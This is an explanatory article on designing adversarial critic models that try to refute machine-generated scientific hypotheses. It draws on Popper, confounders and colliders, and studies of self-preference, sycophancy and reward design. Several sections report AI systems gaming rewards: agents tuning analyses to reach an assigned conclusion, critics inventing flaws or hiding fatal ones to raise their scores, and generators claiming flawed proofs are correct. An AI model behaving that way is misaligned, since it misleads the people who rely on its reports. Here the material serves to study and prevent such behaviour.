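# Adversarial critics for machine-generated scientific hypotheses

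## What an adversarial critic does and the errors it looks for

An adversarial critic is a language model, or an agent built on one, that looks for what is wrong with a scientific hypothesis. An agent is a model that can act over many steps, for instance by running code or searching a database. The hypothesis usually comes from another model, called the generator. A judge, which may be a person, a program or a third model, decides whether the critic's objections are correct. Scientists have always done all three jobs, often within one research group and sometimes alone. Automated systems separate the jobs, which makes it possible to measure how often each part is wrong.

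People are building such critics now because producing an analysis takes much less work than it used to. Until recently, a statistical analysis took a trained person's time, which kept the number of analyses low enough for other trained people to look at many of them. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, point out that agents have reduced the work of producing another analysis to almost nothing, while checking it takes as much work as before. They contrast this with programming, where an agent can run each attempt against a set of tests and wrong programs fail quickly. In biology or medicine, trying another statistical model on the same data mostly adds another explanation that fits. Ruling out explanations takes new experiments, which are as slow as before.

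Submissions are piling up at arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. According to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about 1,300 a day, and has between 150 and 300 volunteers to moderate them. The server now allows each submitter two papers a month, and Jones reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (2026) that this decision has sharpened the debate over how to protect the scientific literature. These figures don't show how many papers contain a false claim, and moderators only keep out obvious junk, without checking whether claims are true. If even that screening is overloaded, checking the claims themselves, which is far slower, is in worse shape.

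Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce an analysis at almost no cost can also try to refute it at almost no cost, and should do so before anyone publishes. They acknowledge that the attempted refutation is another analysis of existing data, and that the experiment needed to settle the matter is as expensive as before.

### One hypothesis through the loop

Suppose a generator examines a national health survey and finds that people with more vitamin D in their blood report fewer symptoms of depression. It proposes that raising vitamin D levels would reduce depression. The critic objects that people in poor health spend less time in the sun, which lowers their vitamin D, and that poor health also contributes to depression. The survey pattern could therefore arise even if vitamin D had no effect on depression.

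The judge now has to check the objection, and the obvious way is to compare people whose health is similar. If the link disappears, the loop rejects the hypothesis. If the link holds only among people with a severe deficiency, the generator can narrow the claim to cover just them. The critic then reviews the narrower claim as a new one, because the generator fitted it to the same data that exposed the problem. If the link is unchanged, the objection fails and the hypothesis moves on, perhaps to another critic or a clinical trial, though this shows only that the critic found no fault that the judge accepted.

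Fa and Culjak ran an experiment close to this one. They gave two agents the same data, from the 2017–2018 round of a large American health survey, and opposite instructions. Agent A had to find evidence that higher vitamin D goes with less depression, and agent B had to find no link. Both could choose which people to exclude, which other variables to adjust for and how to construct the depression score, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

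Each agent delivered what it had been asked for. Agent A found that people scored 0.045 points lower on a standard depression questionnaire for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. Chance would rarely produce a difference at least this large if there were no link (p = 0.0006). Agent B's estimate was practically zero (p = 0.855).

Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions from one dataset, and the conclusions do conflict, but the numbers conflict less. Agent B reported its result per single nanomole. Converted to agent A's scale, its 95% interval (roughly, the range of values that the analysis leaves plausible) runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, and agent A's figure lies just inside that range. Agent B's analysis was therefore too imprecise to show whether agent A was wrong. Agent A's difference of 0.045 points is also too small to matter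 on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. This is a single pair of runs in what Fa and Culjak call a toy setup. But if agent B were the critic and a hurried judge read only its headline, the loop would reject a claim because of a test that could not have detected the effect.

### The errors a critic looks for

A critic can refute a general claim with a counterexample, which is a case that meets the claim's conditions but not its conclusion. The standard example, also used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is the black swan that refutes "all swans are white". The critic has to show both that the bird is a swan and that it is black. Most claims in medicine and social science are about averages, and a single case cannot refute them. For example, one smoker who lives to ninety does not refute the claim that smoking shortens lives on average.

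A causal claim can also fail because of a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and effect that makes the two vary together. Poor health was the confounder in the critic's objection about vitamin D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, but parental neglect might instead lead children both to play more of these games and to get into more fights, which would make neglect the confounder. Aggressive children may also seek out violent games, in which case there is no confounder and the hypothesis has cause and effect reversed.

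A collider is a variable that two others influence, and it causes trouble in the opposite way. For example, a restaurant can stay in business because its food is good or because its location is good, and one with neither soon closes. Someone who eats only at restaurants that are still open will therefore notice that those in poor locations tend to have better food, and may conclude that a poor location improves the food. Staying in business is the collider, and looking only at open restaurants can create this association even if food and location were unrelated among all the restaurants that ever opened.

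Confounders and colliders need opposite treatment, and critics often do harm by treating them alike. Analysts usually adjust for a confounder, that is, compare cases in which it takes the same value. Adjusting for a collider, however, creates an association that was not there. A critic that always advises controlling for more variables will therefore sometimes ruin a sound analysis.

The restaurant example also shows a selection effect, which is any pattern that comes from how cases got into the data. A selection effect doesn't require a collider. For example, a survey conducted at the door of a gym will overstate how much the town exercises, because gym-goers exercise more than most people. Analyses can be selected too. Agents A and B could each try different specifications, and a reader who sees only agent A's final result can't tell how many less convenient ones it passed over. A critic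 that reads the finished write-up has the same problem unless someone kept a record of everything the generator tried.

Two measures describe how well a whole procedure copes with such errors. Its Type I error rate is how often it accepts a finding when there is nothing to find, and its power is how often it accepts a finding when the finding is real. Neither measure is enough on its own. If the judge always agrees with the critic, a critic that objects to everything gives a Type I error rate of zero but rejects every true hypothesis, while one that approves everything gives perfect power but accepts every false one. The Type I error rate tends to rise when the critic misses a flaw, and power falls when the judge believes a false flag, meaning an objection that turns out to be wrong.

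### Refutation and its limits

The idea of testing a claim by trying to break it owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). He began from the logical asymmetry that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black one disproves it. He added that supporting evidence is easy to find for almost any theory, so it should count only when it comes from a test the theory might have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him as also requiring scientists to state beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

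Karl Popper liked to contrast Einstein with Freud. General relativity predicted how far the sun would shift the apparent position of stars seen near it, and when Arthur Eddington measured the shift during the eclipse of 1919, the theory could have failed. Popper thought that psychoanalysis ran no such risk, because it could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and, equally well, a man who jumps in to save the child. Before looking for any particular flaw, a critic can therefore ask what result would count against the hypothesis. If the generator cannot name one, that is already a serious objection.

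Popper held that surviving a test gives no reason to think a theory true, or even probably true; it only entitles scientists to keep using the theory for now. Most people who build critics will want to conclude more than that. Anyone who wants to know whether surviving hypotheses are true more often than the rest needs error rates for the procedure that tested them, which Popper does not supply.

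The French physicist Pierre Duhem described a second difficulty before Popper wrote. A scientist cannot derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone, and has to add auxiliary assumptions about how the instruments work, what else is present and how the measurements relate to the thing of interest. When the prediction fails, at least one of the hypothesis and these assumptions is false, but the scientist cannot tell which from the failure alone.

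The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two cases from astronomy. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, closer to the sun. But Vulcan didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and there was no satisfactory explanation of Mercury's orbit until general relativity. A critic that blamed the theory in both cases would have been wrong about Uranus and right about Mercury, even though the evidence was similar.

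Popper's rule for such rescues was that scientists may save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption only if the change leads to new predictions that could fail. Otherwise, the change is ad hoc. This rule is useful for a judge when a generator blames the data. But the Vulcan and Neptune proposals both satisfy it, since each predicted where astronomers would find a planet, even though only Neptune exists. The rule therefore excludes changes that lead to no new predictions, but it can't determine which assumption is wrong.

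A critic's refutation can be wrong. A test that finds no link between vitamin D and depression is reliable only if the blood measurements are accurate, the questionnaire captures depression, and the sample is large enough to reveal the effect. Popper accepted that even the observations used to refute a theory are open to challenge. He compared the decision to accept one to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and evidence but which a court can later overturn. The judge in the loop makes the same kind of decision about a critic's objection, and a system that treats every objection as final leaves that decision out.

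### Critics that argue and critics that test

The word "critic" covers two things. An arguing critic reads a hypothesis, perhaps with the data and notes behind it, and writes down what seems wrong. A testing critic runs a procedure whose result it does not control, such as a computer search for a counterexample to a conjecture, a statistical test with the analysis fixed in advance, or a laboratory experiment.

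*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) studies agents that try to work out an unknown mechanism, and it includes a self-critique condition and a falsification condition. In the self-critique condition, a separate model call rereads the agent's notes and recent results, then writes a fresh summary that lists open puzzles and up to five earlier beliefs that later evidence contradicted. The agent may use or ignore this summary. In the falsification condition, each candidate explanation comes with a concrete next step and the result to expect if the explanation holds, worded so that a different result refutes it. The system counts the contradictions. Both conditions use evidence, but only the falsification condition requires a prediction before the result comes in.

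The label "adversarial" doesn't indicate which kind of critic a system contains. *HypoForge* (2026) describes its hypothesis generation as adversarial and pits a generator against a discriminator, which scores each batch of hypotheses by estimating how closely it resembles good hypotheses written by humans. This may well be a sensible way to filter out nonsense. But a false hypothesis can closely resemble a good one, as many false hypotheses by good scientists have shown, and the comparison uses no empirical results.

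A critic that runs code can still be arguing rather than testing. Agent B ran real statistics on real data, but it knew which answer it was supposed to reach and could adjust the analysis until it got there. The same calculation would have been a test if somebody had fixed the exclusions, the adjustments and the depression score before either agent saw the data.

Critics that argue are still useful, because someone has to think of an objection before anyone can test it. The suspicion that poor health causes both low vitamin D and depression, for example, comes from knowing something about sick people. Many hypotheses also have no test that anyone can afford to run this year. But if another language model judges the argument, it may mistake a persuasive objection for a correct one. For this reason, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's own judgment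 lowest among checks and formal proof checkers highest. A comparison of equally healthy people, fixed in advance, would be a better way to settle the vitamin D objection. If low vitamin D and depression were still linked, poor health could not be the whole explanation, at least to the extent that the survey measured health properly.

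## Setting up the critic's information, tools and independence

Anyone building a critic has to choose its model, what it reads, which tools it has and what happens when it objects. A poor choice can lead the critic to favor the hypothesis even if nobody rewards it for doing so. Most measurements of these effects come from medicine, mathematics and programming rather than from scientific hypotheses, so they indicate the direction of each effect more reliably than its size.

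### The same model or another

The simplest critic is a second copy of the generator, but models tend to rate their own output too highly, a bias called self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The study compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven, so the answer's quality cancels out. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, the smallest of the eight.

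A model may prefer its own answers because of their style. It may also repeat its mistakes. If it wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will make that claim as the generator and accept it as the critic. The ranking experiment can't separate these explanations. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether the models that wrote them or the other judges ranked them more accurately. Repeated mistakes are the bigger problem for a critic because rewriting the hypothesis in another style wouldn't expose them.

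A programming experiment gives some evidence that copies of the same model make overlapping errors. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role on 105 tasks. The model solved 77% of them unaided, 77% after criticising its own code, 77% with a separate reviewer and 75% with two. If the two reviewers had made independent errors, the second should have caught some of what the first missed. Qiu and Gill attribute the failure of self-criticism to one model making the same mistakes in both roles, but they didn't test this with a different model.

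Using a different model as the critic only helps if it makes different mistakes from the generator, and a close relative may not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge image descriptions, found a preference for relatives in nine of twelve pairings of models built on Qwen. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference values from -38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models underrate their own answers. A critic from another developer is the better default, but the builder should still measure how often it misses the same known errors as the generator.

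### Shared or fresh context

A critic can continue in the generator's session and see the whole conversation, or start in a new session that contains only what the builder puts there. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate at correcting the error was on average 64.5% lower when it was in the model's own reply. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because the models could evidently correct the error when it was in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap.

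Tsui traces the gap to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Training data produced by reasoning models contains many corrections, so the gap may be much smaller in current models. He also collected real errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A fresh session therefore catches some real errors, but catching most of them probably requires a critic with different knowledge, or a test.

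*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) made the comparison more directly. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. He scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of real problems reported. A reviewer in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh-session score was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

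This is a small study, and Song excluded one run because he couldn't confirm that its records were unedited model output. The main reason to use a fresh session is that it requires almost nothing extra. It also lets the builder decide what the critic sees.

### What to hide from the critic

The generator's reasoning is the first thing to withhold from the critic, because an argument that misled one model may mislead another. Song's results give weak support for keeping the critic's reading short. Reviewers in a fresh session who also saw the original request scored 23.8%, somewhat below those who saw only the finished text, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A scientific critic does need a record of every analysis the generator tried, which the builder can provide with the results but without the generator's commentary.

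Hiding the author's name has the narrower benefit of making a model more even-handed between its own answer and another's. Choi and colleagues (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed the labels that showed debating models which model had given which answer. According to Song, this reduced the gap between one model's tendency to adopt another's answer and its tendency to keep its own from 0.608 to 0.024. But hiding names doesn't eliminate self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so the models seem to respond to something in the answers themselves.

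It would be easier to leave everything in the prompt and tell the critic to ignore parts of it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor compared each decision with the one the same model made when the text didn't mention race or gender.

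Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender somewhat reduced its average bias towards particular groups, but moved its individual decisions further from those it made with race and gender redacted. The average distance rose from 3.85 to 4.64 on a log-odds scale, and to 9.24 when the model was asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known race and gender. Sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model and giving that copy's answer to the original did work.

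Even then, the original model didn't always adopt the blinded copy's verdict. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 did so 83% of the time when the copy's verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't. A builder should therefore delete whatever the critic should not see from the text, and should not let a model that has seen it revise the blinded verdict.

### Deference to a stated conclusion

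The critic has to see the hypothesis, but models often accept a claim because someone has stated it. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested this in *BrokenMath* with 504 false theorems. They gave GPT-5-mini problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, along with the correct solutions, and had it turn each problem into a plausible false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the statements and discarded the poor ones. For example, one original problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version was to prove that a nonzero solution exists, although none does.

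Petrov and colleagues asked ten models to prove these statements. The best replies disprove the statement and recover the true theorem. Some replies only point out that the statement is false, and others prove the true theorem without saying that the original statement was false. Petrov and colleagues call a reply sycophantic if it offers a proof of the false statement. GPT-5 did best but still gave such proofs 29.0% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time. Another model classified the replies and agreed with human labels in 95% of the cases checked. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

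The models accepted false statements more often when the problems were hard for them. GPT-5 accepted the false version of a proof problem 21.5% of the time when it could solve the true version, and 47.7% of the time when it couldn't. Nobody yet knows whether a new scientific hypothesis is true, so a critic will usually be working on problems that are hard for it.

Petrov and colleagues also tested whether models accept their own fabricated theorems. They asked a model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its reply with one of the false statements, and asked it to prove that statement as if it were its own. The models accepted false theorems more often than when a user had supplied them, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Because the models hadn't written the theorems and were asked to prove them rather than criticize them, the experiment shows how readily a generator builds on a false claim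 in its own session, but is weaker evidence of how a separate critic would judge that claim. The result still fits Tsui's finding about errors in a model's own reply.

More elaborate set-ups reduced false proofs but did not eliminate them. In one, a Qwen model wrote four answers and compared them in pairs to pick a winner, which lowered the rate of false proofs by 5.4 points for a small model and 8.6 points for a large one. The reduction could have been much larger, but the models often chose a false proof when one of the other answers was sound. In another set-up, the model checked and revised a single answer several times. This lowered the rate by 7.6 points for the large model and 12.5 points for the small one, which still produced false proofs 43.1% of the time.

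Other remedies helped less. Retraining the small model on about 13,000 examples lowered its rate from 55.6% to 51.0%, and choosing among 16 answers by the model's stated confidence made little difference. Asking a model to prove a statement assumes the statement is true, so a critic should be asked whether the hypothesis is true, false or unsettled.

### Tools, evidence and false consensus

A critic that only reads text can spot a contradiction or recall that a similar idea failed. Tools can help it get evidence for its suspicions. With a search tool, it can check whether a cited paper supports the claim, and with code and data, it can rerun the analysis. Before running each test, the critic should write down the test and the result that would count against the hypothesis, so that it can't hunt for a convenient result as agent B could.

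Tools help only if the outcome of an argument depends on evidence. Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review shows how it can depend on something else. The protocol is for code review, and Qiu and Gill didn't test it on scientific hypotheses. The main agent writes a program, a reviewer lists its bugs, and a third agent checks whether those bugs are real and whether the reviewer missed any. Qiu and Gill call the third agent the critic, but "checker" is clearer here because it criticises the review.

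The reviewer and the checker exchange comments for up to five rounds, stopping when they agree. The program stays unchanged during this exchange. The main agent then makes the changes they agreed on, and the review starts again on the new version. The process ends early only if the reviewer finds nothing wrong and the checker agrees at once.

On the 105 programming tasks, the protocol raised the share solved from 77% to 87%. A rival system with five agents, whose three reviewers don't see one another's comments, solved 82% according to the results table, though the paper's text also gives 85%. The five-point lead over the table's figure is about five tasks, which could be luck. On 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, the main agent alone fixed 71.6%. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2% and used about four and a half times as much text.

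Qiu and Gill then measured review quality by comparing the reviews with human reviewers' comments on 100 real code changes. Their protocol came last, with an F1 of 0.457 against 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer approved a faulty change and the checker raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the checker gave in, and the final review left out the bug. In another, the reviewer mixed one real bug with several vague worries, and the checker agreed with all of them and added one of its own. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, which is easy to mistake for independent confirmation because two agents have looked at the problem and reached the same verdict.

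To address this, Qiu and Gill gave the checker three possible verdicts instead of two. It can agree with the reviewer, disagree by citing code that contradicts the reviewer, or raise a concern without citing such code. If it raises a concern, the reviewer must either cite code that confirms the bug or cite code that refutes it and drop the point. This raised the F1 to 0.533, the highest of the five methods compared. But they tested the change on the same 100 code changes in which they had found the problem, so it may do worse on new ones. The scoring also penalises valid comments that no human reviewer made.

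The distinction between evidence and concern also applies in science, but the rule for settling concerns doesn't. A programmer can often settle a doubt by reading the code, while the evidence that would settle a doubt about vitamin D and depression may not exist yet. A critic that had to drop every objection it couldn't prove would drop many correct ones, so a scientific critic needs to be able to leave an objection open and name the test that would settle it.

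### Verdicts and the number of rounds

The builder also has to decide what an objection does. If it blocks the hypothesis, the generator can't ignore it, but any mistaken objection may block a true hypothesis. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) tested a critic that could reject a draft reply up to twice, in chats where a user insists on a common misconception. Claude Sonnet 4 sided with the misconception in 42 of 437 chats without the system and in 6 with it. A plain instruction to be truthful reduced the number to 9.

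On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the plain instruction did better than the whole system, with 8.5% of replies siding with the misconception compared with 14.2% for the system. Shah thinks this is because the veto applied only when a risk score passed a threshold, and the Gemini chats stayed below it. Another weakness is that after the second veto, the system sends out the last rewrite without checking it. Anyone who builds a veto should find out when it can take effect and what happens after the last round.

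A score is easier to combine with other information, but it depends on how harsh the critic is. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A pass mark that suits one critic may be far too strict or lenient for another. If the critic only advises, a false flag does little harm, but the generator can ignore a correct objection. A reasonable compromise is for the critic to file objections and a separate judge to rule on them, with the hypothesis on hold while an objection backed by evidence is pending.

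More rounds can help if each adds new evidence or another real check, as the repeated checking in BrokenMath did. But the generator may just use them to reword the hypothesis. Suppose it starts with "raising vitamin D levels reduces depression". After one objection this becomes "may reduce depression in some people", and after another "may be related to some aspects of mood". Each version answers the latest objection, but the last has almost no content. The loop would record a hypothesis that survived three rounds of criticism, when it should have dropped the original claim after the first.

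BrokenMath contains the closest measurement of this. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check a statement before proving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.1 points. Across the models, most of the improvement came from replies that corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version. This is fairly harmless in a competition problem, because a similar statement is true. A false scientific hypothesis may have no similar true version, and a reader who sees only the final wording won't learn that the original failed.

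Rounds of review can also make sound work worse. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, the reviewer raised a question about what would happen if a user called a function in an unusual way. The checker didn't reject the question as irrelevant, so the main agent added code to handle such calls, and the result failed the tests that a simpler fix had passed.

### Assigned and real dissent

Most critics are told to find fault, which makes them devil's advocates. In a 2001 study, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in others than people assigned to play devil's advocate. The study was about people in groups, so it doesn't show how a language model responds to criticism. But it raises the question of how much an objection is worth when the critic would have objected anyway.

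A judge can learn only from the content of such a critic's objections, because the critic would have objected to a true hypothesis too. An instruction to be tough can also make a model overcorrect. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it went from favouring the user to favouring the other side. A critic with a similar instruction might raise more false alarms without getting any better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

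A model probably comes closest to real dissent when it reaches its own conclusion before seeing the generator's. The five-agent system that Qiu and Gill tested attempts this by telling each reviewer to work out what a correct program would do before reading the proposed one. But the proposed program is in the same prompt, and Christian and Mazor's results suggest that a model can't ignore what is already there. It is safer to ask for the critic's own answer in a separate call that leaves out the hypothesis. If the critic then disagrees, it is because it read the evidence differently. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a critic finds more real flaws.

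### A critic to copy

The specification below puts these choices together. The parts have some support individually, but the combination is untested.

1. Run the critic on a model from a different developer than the generator's, and start a new session for every hypothesis.
2. Before showing it the hypothesis, give it the research question and a description of the data. Ask what it would conclude, which other explanations it would consider and how it would tell them apart. Save the answer.
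3. Then show it the exact hypothesis, the result that would refute it, the data, and a list of every analysis the generator ran. Leave out the generator's reasoning, its confidence and all names.
4. Use neutral instructions, such as: "Decide whether this hypothesis is true, false or unsettled by the evidence. Report only flaws that would change that decision. If you find none, say so."
5. Allow it to search the literature and run code. Have it record each test, and the result that would count against the hypothesis, before running the test. Keep a log of every run.
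6. Require a label on each objection: "evidence", with the passage, calculation or result that supports it, or "concern", with the test that would settle it.
7. Let the generator reply once to each objection, with evidence and without changing the hypothesis. A separate judge, who also doesn't see any names, then rules on the objection.
8. Reject the hypothesis if the judge upholds an evidence objection that defeats it. Keep unsettled concerns attached to it as open questions, so that nobody mistakes it for a hypothesis without known problems.
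9. Treat any rewording as a new hypothesis with a new critic, and show the judge all earlier versions. Abandon the idea after two rejected versions unless new data arrive. The limit of two is a convenience, and a builder with a record of past hypotheses can set a better one.

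## Rewarding the critic for real flaws

The critic specified above can run on an off-the-shelf model. A builder can improve it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. Both training the critic and comparing two prompts by their results require a rule for scoring criticism. Several natural rules reward the wrong behaviour, and simple arithmetic can show this before any training.

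### Silence, noise and lucky verdicts

One option is to reward the critic when the final hypothesis succeeds. Suppose the critic earns 1 point if a hypothesis passes the loop and later proves true, and nothing otherwise. If it gives the hypothesis a 5% chance of being true, its expected reward is 0.05 points for reporting no flaws and 0 for getting the hypothesis rejected. A critic trained this way may still point out flaws that the generator can repair, because a repaired hypothesis is more likely to succeed. But it learns not to report fatal flaws, which matter most.

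Deducting a point from the critic for each hypothesis that passes and then fails would improve the incentive, since staying silent would lose it 0.90 points on average. But the score couldn't be calculated until the hypothesis was known to be right or wrong, which may take years, and it wouldn't show which of ten objections had helped.

Rewarding a critic for every objection encourages it to invent flaws, because it can always write another objection and an invented flaw earns as much as a real one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a milder form of this problem in CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them. They also compared critiques, and OpenAI rewarded CriticGPT for writing the kind they preferred. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented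 more. OpenAI could adjust the search for a good critique to favour longer ones, which found more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone.

A builder who has old hypotheses, some known to be true and some false, can instead reward the critic for judging them correctly. This removes the incentive to be silent or noisy, but the critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked a small model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems while it could see the correct solution, and kept only the critiques that reached the right verdict. They read samples of 30 by hand and found the content accurate in 80% of one sample and 77% of another. So even with the correct solution available, roughly one in five of these critiques reached the right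 verdict with faulty reasoning.

When a critic is rewarded for its verdicts, the mix of right and wrong examples also matters. Yang and colleagues used such critiques to prepare their own critic, which they call a verifier, and then trained it by reinforcement learning to say whether a solution was right. In one run, about 75% of the solutions were wrong, so a critic could be right about 75% of the time by always answering "false". The model soon drifted towards doing so. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

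Balancing makes the critic too lenient when most of a generator's hypotheses are false, unless the builder corrects its estimates after training. Suppose a critic trained on equal numbers of true and false hypotheses gives a new one a 50% chance of being true. If nine in ten of the hypotheses it now reviews are false, the same evidence should give that hypothesis only a 10% chance.

### A reward with a penalty

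A more promising rule pays only for flaws that the judge confirms, and charges for false flags. Let the critic earn +1 for a confirmed flaw, −c for a rejected one and 0 for saying nothing. If the judge will confirm an objection with probability p, raising it earns on average

p − c(1 − p).

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the critic should raise an objection if it has more than a 50% chance of being confirmed. With c = 3, the chance must be more than 75%. A builder who wants only objections with at least a 90% chance can set c to 9.

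Yang and colleagues use the c = 1 version to evaluate a system that solves mathematics problems and may decline to answer. The system gets +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, their smaller system averaged −0.60 when it had to answer everything by majority vote and −0.13 when it could decline answers that the critic judged doubtful. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer, which a score that counted only right answers would not have rewarded.

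However, the threshold depends on what the judge will confirm, not on what is true. If the judge confirms invented flaws with probability f, each one earns the critic f − c(1 − f) on average, so inventing flaws raises the critic's expected score when f exceeds the same c/(1 + c). With c = 1 and a judge that confirms 60% of invented flaws, each one earns 0.2 points on average. Ten of them earn 2 points, while an honest critic that finds the one real flaw earns at most 1. If the judge confirmed only 40%, each invented flaw would lose 0.2 points on average.

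Raising the penalty c to 3 would make a critic lose points on average by inventing flaws for the judge that believes 60% of them, but a high penalty can also discourage a critic from reporting real flaws. If the judge confirms real flaws only 70% of the time because some are hard to explain, a critic that is certain of a flaw expects 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points for reporting it and does better by saying nothing. The scheme therefore works only if c/(1 + c) is above the rate at which the judge confirms invented flaws and below the rate at which it confirms real ones. If those rates are close, only a narrow range of penalties works.

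The rate at which the judge accepts invented flaws is also likely to rise during training. As the critic tries many kinds of objection, reinforcement learning strengthens those that earn points, including any false ones that this judge tends to accept. A judge that does well on ordinary mistakes may do badly on these. The builder should keep measuring the rate on the trained critic's own false flags, and should use a different model from the critic as the judge because self-preference could raise the rate further. Rewarding each distinct flaw only once, and only if it would change the decision, removes the easier ways to collect points.

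### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards its critic

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic on both its verdict and its reasons. The critic reads a mathematics problem and a proposed proof, lists any flaws in the proof, and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

To train the critic, they collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of these proofs on the same scale. If the critic used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's. For example, if the mathematician gave a proof 0, the critic earned 1 for also giving it 0, and 0.5 for giving it 0.5.

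This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. Suppose a proof fails because its third step divides by a number that might be zero. The critic could miss this, report a nonexistent gap in the fifth step, score the proof 0 and still earn the full reward. Over many proofs, it could learn to recognise bad ones by their general appearance and then make up a problem to report.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws a critic reports exist and whether they justify its score. Mathematicians first rated a set of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce those ratings. Shao and colleagues then continued training the critic, multiplying the reward for its score by the meta-verifier's rating. The critic now earned nothing for reporting the imaginary gap in the fifth step if the meta-verifier detected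 the mistake, even though 0 was the right score for the proof.

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise could come from invented flaws that the meta-verifier did not recognise as invented. New ratings by mathematicians would have settled this.

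Shao and colleagues then used the critic to reward a generator. The generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the critic easily found errors, so they made it write an analysis of each proof after writing it. In the total reward, the proof had a weight of 0.76 and the analysis 0.24. The generator earned points on the analysis for predicting the critic's score and for describing real flaws. The table shows the total reward when the meta-verifier gives the analysis full marks.

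| Critic's score for the proof | Generator predicts that score | Generator claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Admitting an error always earns more reward than hiding it, and fixing the error earns the most. A generator of scientific hypotheses could be rewarded similarly for naming the weakest point of its own hypothesis, as long as there is a way to check that the weakness is real.

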